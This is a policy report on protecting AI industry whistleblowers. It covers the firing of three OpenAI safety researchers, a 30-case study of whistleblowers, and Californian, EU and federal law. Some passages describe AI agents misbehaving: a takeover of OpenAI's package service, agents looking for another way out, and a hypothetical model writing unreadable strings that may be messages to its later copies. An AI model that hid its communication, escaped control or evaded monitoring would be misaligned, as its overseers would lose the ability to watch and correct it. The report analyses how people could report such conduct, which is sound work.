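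The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak recalls hearing that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang she was fired for accessing an executive's email. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes her reply that she had needed the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it didn't do. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

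OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, the company also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

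The most important facts are still missing. Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI was not more specific about its reasons, and the company has not made public what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule each of them broke. The researchers say they never got a written explanation of this either. They published a letter about their dismissal, but apparently not their conversations with Greenblatt, and some of those messages may no longer exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", but the setting may have deleted evidence that would have cleared them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

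Some of the evidence supports OpenAI, which had tolerated blunt public criticism from the same people. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. In another, Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10%. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates in one day and gave them reasons that aren't obviously consistent. That could mean that the reasons were pretexts, or simply that the three had done different things. The public record doesn't establish whether OpenAI retaliated.

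Employees can't tell which account is true any better than outsiders can, and some of them may soon have to decide whether to raise a concern of their own. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it. Staff can therefore learn little from the denial. If the researchers' account is true, people can be fired for pressing a safety concern, and if OpenAI's is true, they can be fired for mishandling information in ways that the company won't describe, even if their work includes talking to investigators. In either case, a cautious employee will tell outsiders as little as possible.

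It is less certain how many employees have become more cautious. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute. Mowshowitz noticed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may be frightened, but they may also agree with the decision or be following legal advice.

### What has happened since

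On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked for answers by 13 November, although such a letter doesn't legally oblige a company to respond. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the warnings that two employees gave executives before the Hugging Face break-in.

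On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

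This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and it is better than a simple veto. But it works badly for unexplained anomalies, because when an employee tells Apollo that something about a training run seemed wrong, nobody can confirm it yet. The three dismissed researchers regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Balesni recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

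### The employer's case for secrecy

Any company in OpenAI's position would have investigated a leak about the design of its newest model. Such designs may decide which company wins the commercial race, and companies can also have a safety reason for keeping them secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the reporting on Astra might start an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Anthropic withholds its model architectures even from METR because it considers the risk of a leak too high.

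An employer can't let employees each follow their own conscience about what to tell outsiders. If 3,000 employees did so and one in 1,000 made a serious misjudgement each year, the company would have three damaging leaks a year, even though nearly everyone had behaved well. Employers also have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, so OpenAI's silence isn't evidence that it has something to hide.

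These arguments justify strict rules, but not leaving employees unsure what the rules are. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could do this without revealing anything about their case. Clear rules would probably also protect its secrets better, because people who have to guess will sometimes guess wrong.

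Methods for finding leakers can also deter people who have leaked nothing from raising concerns. AIWI's summary of public reports about AI companies describes a tool OpenAI built that uses internal messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the reports. Such a tool is a reasonable response to theft, but it may make an employee who has opened a worrying document hesitate to ask a colleague about it.

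Good internal channels can support both secrecy and safety. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that they could let a company tackle problems early and make people less likely to take their fears and documents elsewhere. Harris tried every internal channel he could find before he began posting hints on LinkedIn.

### Thirty whistleblowers

A few famous cases can give a misleading picture of what usually happens to people who speak up. For a more systematic view, Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where they could not find an answer, they give a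 range whose lower figure counts only confirmed cases and whose upper figure also counts every unclear one.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral motive. People like to describe their own motives as noble, so the researchers compared several accounts of each case. Many whistleblowers had other motives too, including a grudge in at least a third of cases and money in about a quarter. A company can therefore often find a grudge behind a complaint, but the complaint may still be correct.

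Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. AIWI found a similar path in its six named cases from AI and technology companies. Most people reported internally first and went to regulators or legislators after that failed. A company that ignores an internal warning may therefore face the same warning later in public.

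Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the 30 people. The most common form was harassment, in 27% to 37% of cases, followed by unjust dismissal in 20% to 30%. At least four people received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, made little difference to 23% to 40%, and helped 17% to 30%. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The results in AIWI's cases were also mixed. Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, still worked at the company in March 2026, and Microsoft had changed the product.

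These percentages don't give the odds for an ordinary employee. People who raise a problem privately and get a manager to fix it don't appear on lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample probably overstates how often people suffer. It also leaves out those whose warnings achieved nothing and those who never spoke, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that they selected only successful cases. People who want anonymity are less likely to become famous, which may explain why the sample includes so few of them. Even if the sample were otherwise typical, it has only 30 cases, so chance could move a figure such as 60% by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

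The study is also a limited guide for anyone worried about an AI system. At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported, most often fraud or a breach of safety rules, but an engineer who has seen an agent do something strange may not know whether anyone has done anything wrong.

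## What whistleblower law protects, and the gap for unexplained anomalies

Most whistleblower laws give little help to someone who reports an unexplained anomaly, because legislators wrote them mainly for people who catch an employer breaking the law. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person for making it, which depends on who made the report, what it was about, who received it and what the person believed. The law also needs a remedy, such as compensation or reinstatement, for people whose employers punish them anyway.

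Most laws use one of two standards. Good faith means that the whistleblower honestly believes what she reports. Reasonable belief, or "reasonable cause to believe", also requires facts that would lead a sensible person in her position to think the same. Under either standard, she can keep her protection even if she turns out to be wrong.

In an invented case, a researcher on the safety team of a large AI developer in San Francisco notices that a model in training sometimes finishes a task early and spends the remaining time writing unreadable strings of characters into a shared folder. Nobody can explain it. She suspects that the model is leaving messages for later copies of itself, which could be dangerous, but she can't name a law that anyone has broken. She tells her manager, and a week later the company fires her.

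### California's general law

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* therefore describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for AI staff, since most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in the state.

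The section, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, protects employees who report information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of a law or regulation. It also protects people who refuse to take part in something illegal, and those whom the employer suspects of planning a report. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies.

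The researcher reported to the right person, but she had no violation to report, so the section doesn't protect her. If she had spent another month on the strings and found that one was a stranger's password the model had used to enter another company's server, she could reasonably have suspected unlawful access. The section therefore best protects someone who has already diagnosed the anomaly. This gives a careful employee a reason to keep quiet while she investigates, even if the test is still running.

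Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality. The Institute for Law & AI explains that since 2016 a federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the researcher showed the strings to an official because they worried her, her employer might be able to sue her as well as fire her.

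### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 goes further and protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. It applies only to "covered employees", defined in FindLaw's copy of the law as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's package store and finds odd files in it probably doesn't. Contractors don't qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

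A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, the same threshold that made the Hugging Face break-in so hard to report. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about an earlier draft, imagined tests showing that a model could guide terrorists in building conventional explosives. An employee who reported this would probably still have no protection, because conventional explosives aren't on the list.

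The researcher's suspicion fits the third category, since a model that secretly passes messages to its successors may be evading control. But she would need reasonable grounds to connect unreadable text with a disaster on that scale, and she doesn't know what the text is for.

SB 53 also protects her if she reports that the developer has violated the state's transparency law for frontier AI. A large developer can violate that law by breaking its own published safety framework. If the framework promises that staff can monitor everything the developer's models write to each other, the strings may be evidence of a violation, and she doesn't have to show any danger.

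This route helps employees of companies that have made many commitments. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, advised California against limiting protection for reports of danger to cases where a company had broken its own policies, because that would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 doesn't impose that limit, but it creates a milder version of the same incentive, since employees have less to report when their company's framework is vague.

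### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to FindLaw's text of the retaliation section, the company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Monthly updates make it harder to drop a case without a decision, as may have happened after OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board in late May.

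An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation. The ban on retaliation has a stricter test, which requires reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion is therefore entitled to monthly updates, but the ban may not protect her if the company works out who she is. On a small team, the subject of the report could easily identify her.

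The rules on evidence are more generous. An employee only has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. When deciding whether to grant relief, the court must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees.

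In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers object that SB 53, unlike other Californian whistleblower laws, doesn't explicitly let people recover lost earnings or compensation for distress. SB 53 does cover lawyers' fees, and employees can combine its remedies with those under other laws. But section 1102.5, the obvious choice, requires a suspected violation.

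### Securities law

Employees of companies listed on a stock exchange have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company have long been listed, and Anthropic now is too.

SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. A confidentiality agreement that discourages such contact violates the rule even if it never silences anyone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. OpenAI's former exit agreements prompted a complaint to the SEC on similar grounds.

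Whistleblowers who bring the SEC a successful case can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. These awards are a strong incentive to report fraud, but without a violation there is no penalty and therefore no award.

Securities law would help the researcher only if her observation contradicted something the company had told investors. If its share prospectus had stated that staff could read all communication between its models, the unreadable strings might be evidence that the company had misled investors. If the prospectus had only warned in general terms that models can be unpredictable, she would have nothing to report under securities law.

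### The EU directive and the AI Office

The European Union protects whistleblowers through a directive that member states write into national law. Since 2 August 2026, it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. According to BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations*, people who reported breaches before then had to rely mainly on anonymity, although the directive may already have covered some AI matters, such as data privacy and product safety.

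The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who the whistleblower is. The inbox is especially useful for an unexplained anomaly, because the first report is unlikely to contain everything an investigator needs.

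The directive also concerns breaches of law, but it covers potential breaches and requires only reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The AI Act also gives employees more to report than American law does. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm). If the researcher's employer refused to look into the strings, she could reasonably suspect that it was neglecting this duty. Her case would be weaker if the company had investigated properly and she disagreed with its conclusion.

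All this is most useful to someone who works in Europe. The researcher in San Francisco could probably report to the AI Office, since her employer sells its models in the EU. But if the company found out and fired her, she would have to challenge the dismissal in an American court, where the directive is unlikely to help.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors anywhere in the United States. They could report to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. The bill would cover reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and failures to respond appropriately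 to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill doesn't require a danger to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have been able to report "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts haven't interpreted the phrase to require a catastrophe. A person who won a retaliation case could get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages. The company could not override these rights with a confidentiality agreement or force the dispute into private arbitration.

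Congress has not passed the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that it was still pending, and that Grassley had tried in late September to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent. In June he and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. If the whistleblower bill is still pending when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has support from both parties and may well survive the change, but AI staff can't rely on it yet.

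Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could reduce the researcher's protection. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If those rules also replaced SB 53's section on retaliation, and Congress had not yet passed Grassley's bill, the researcher would lose the only Californian statute that protects reports of danger as such.

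### What the bill's supporters want to change

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They know of no other federal whistleblower law with this condition. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, the company could defend itself by citing almost anything it had done.

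In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its package service within hours of discovering the agents' takeover. Suppose an employee had warned a federal agency on 7 July that the agents would look for another way out. OpenAI could have replied that it had found and repaired the flaw, and the employee would have had to show that a competent repair was an inadequate response. This requirement would give companies a legal reason to settle on a plausible explanation early. It also creates a problem for anyone who reports a danger the company doesn't know about, because the company can't have failed to respond to it.

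The other changes that Gitau and colleagues propose concern the ways in which AI companies can put pressure on people:

- Researchers at outside evaluation organisations often have no contract of their own with the developer whose model they test, so the bill doesn't cover them if the developer retaliates. Gitau and colleagues would include anyone whom a company has given access under a written agreement.
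- The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about whether shares that an employee has not yet fully earned count as lost pay.
- Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing the job can mean leaving the country.
- The bill makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against someone who has already come forward, but doesn't forbid companies to write them. A government study in March 2026 found that such agreements can deter people even when no court would enforce them.

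The first change has a precedent. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, eight years after passing the law.

### Where protection begins and ends

The researcher's legal protection depends almost as much on whom she tells as on what she saw. The table compares four versions of her case. It omits securities law, which would help her only if she suspected the company had misled investors.

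| Who reports, and to whom | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher tells only her manager | Only for a suspected violation | Only for a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency law | Only for a suspected breach of EU law | For a specific danger that the company has failed to address |
| Researcher tells an outside evaluator | No | No | Generally no | No |
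| Researcher tells a regulator | Only for a suspected violation | On the same conditions, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Contractor tells a manager or regulator | Usually no | No | On the same condition | On the same condition |

She has no clear protection in any of these versions if all she can report is unexplained strings. Her best chance under current law is to show that the company has broken its own framework or, in Europe, that it has neglected its duty to assess the risk.

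Telling an outside evaluator is the riskiest choice under all four sets of rules, because none of them lists evaluators among the people an employee may tell. Yet an organisation like METR may be the only outsider able to help her find out what the strings mean. She needs her employer's permission to talk to one, and the October dismissals at OpenAI showed that employers and employees can disagree bitterly about what such permission covers.

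She also has to choose the right office. SB 53's list of recipients for reports of danger doesn't include California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports there. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she told that office about a suspected violation, but neither law would clearly protect her if she reported only a danger.

The contractor's legal protection depends on the contract. Section 1102.5 treats a company that uses workers from a staffing firm as an employer, so an agency worker who reported a violation might have a claim against the AI developer, but a self-employed consultant probably wouldn't.

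### What companies promise their own staff

A company can promise more than the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest overall, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. Some companies did much better on one criterion, "speak-up culture".

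| Company | Speak-up score | What its framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports of noncompliance; protection from retaliation; a route to the board; no non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Defined channels for security incidents and compliance issues; anonymous reports; a promise to address them promptly |
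| Microsoft | 75% | Existing reporting channels with optional anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for reports of noncompliance, including reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise in the framework not to retaliate |

Most of the others scored 10% or less. The scores measure only what the frameworks contain, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not do what it has committed to on paper. The scores can also miss promises made elsewhere. OpenAI's ban on retaliation, for example, is in a separate whistleblowing policy, so an employee who compared only the scores could wrongly conclude that the company had made no such promise.

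The highest-scoring promises are mostly about noncompliance with the company's own framework. Like section 1102.5, they suit an employee who can name the rule that was broken. OpenAI's policy covers concerns about AI safety more generally, so it seems to fit the researcher's case better than Anthropic's framework does, despite the gap of 65 percentage points. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement terms is more useful to former employees, because it leaves them free to criticise the company publicly. Where a promise goes beyond the law, the company usually decides for itself whether it has kept it.

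### Objections to broader protection

If the law protected every honest worry, companies could probably handle the extra reports, even if many were false alarms. If a developer with 3,000 employees received one report a year for every 50 of them, it would get 60 reports. At three days of an investigator's time each, they would take 180 working days, which is less than one full-time job. Protecting people from retaliation also doesn't oblige a company to stop a test or agree with them. The public office that receives reports needs enough staff too, and Beri and Baker recommend that it advise people who aren't sure whether they have reasonable grounds. AIWI already runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

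Abuse is a harder problem, because an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report first to make her dismissal look like retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, which would make this tactic more effective. Employers could still rebut the presumption with evidence, such as records of poor work made before the report. But the risk of abuse is a good reason to require at least an honest belief.

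The second objection is that whistleblowers may leak secrets. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' methods by hiring away their staff, and could spread information about dangerous capabilities. This is why the American laws and the federal bill protect only reports to managers, investigators and officials. Bullock and Arnold argue that a secure government office could reassure companies further, because employees would know where to send sensitive material.

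Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect people who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Their case is strongest when an official has ignored clear evidence and weaker for an anomaly nobody understands, since the public can't diagnose it either and publication might reveal how to reproduce it.

Critics on the other side say the penalties are too small to deter a rich company. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The maximum penalty under section 1102.5 is about one week of that pay. The federal bill would award double back pay, but if a court left out equity, an engineer who was out of work for a year would receive twice her cash salary of about $280,000, which only replaces what she would have earned in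 total. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be much harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

### A standard for dangers nobody can explain

In other industries, the law already protects people who report danger without naming a broken law. Federal law covers railway workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. Illinois protects employees in every industry who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois and New York both have general laws that go beyond legal violations, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state that does.

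Adopting the Illinois standard in California would help the researcher, because she would no longer have to link the strings to mass casualties or convince a court that her belief was reasonable. Her claim could still fail because of the word "specific". Bullock and Arnold expect that similar wording in the federal bill will probably not protect fears of highly speculative harms, and a company's lawyers would surely call hers speculative.

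The railway standard suits her better because it depends on the condition the worker has seen and doesn't require a forecast of the harm. Lawmakers could write an equivalent for AI by listing conditions that an employee may always report in good faith, such as a model communicating in a form nobody can read, interfering with its monitoring or gaining unauthorised access. The list would miss some new kinds of behaviour, so the law would also need a general clause. Under such a law, the researcher could report the strings on the day she found them and leave others to establish what they were for.
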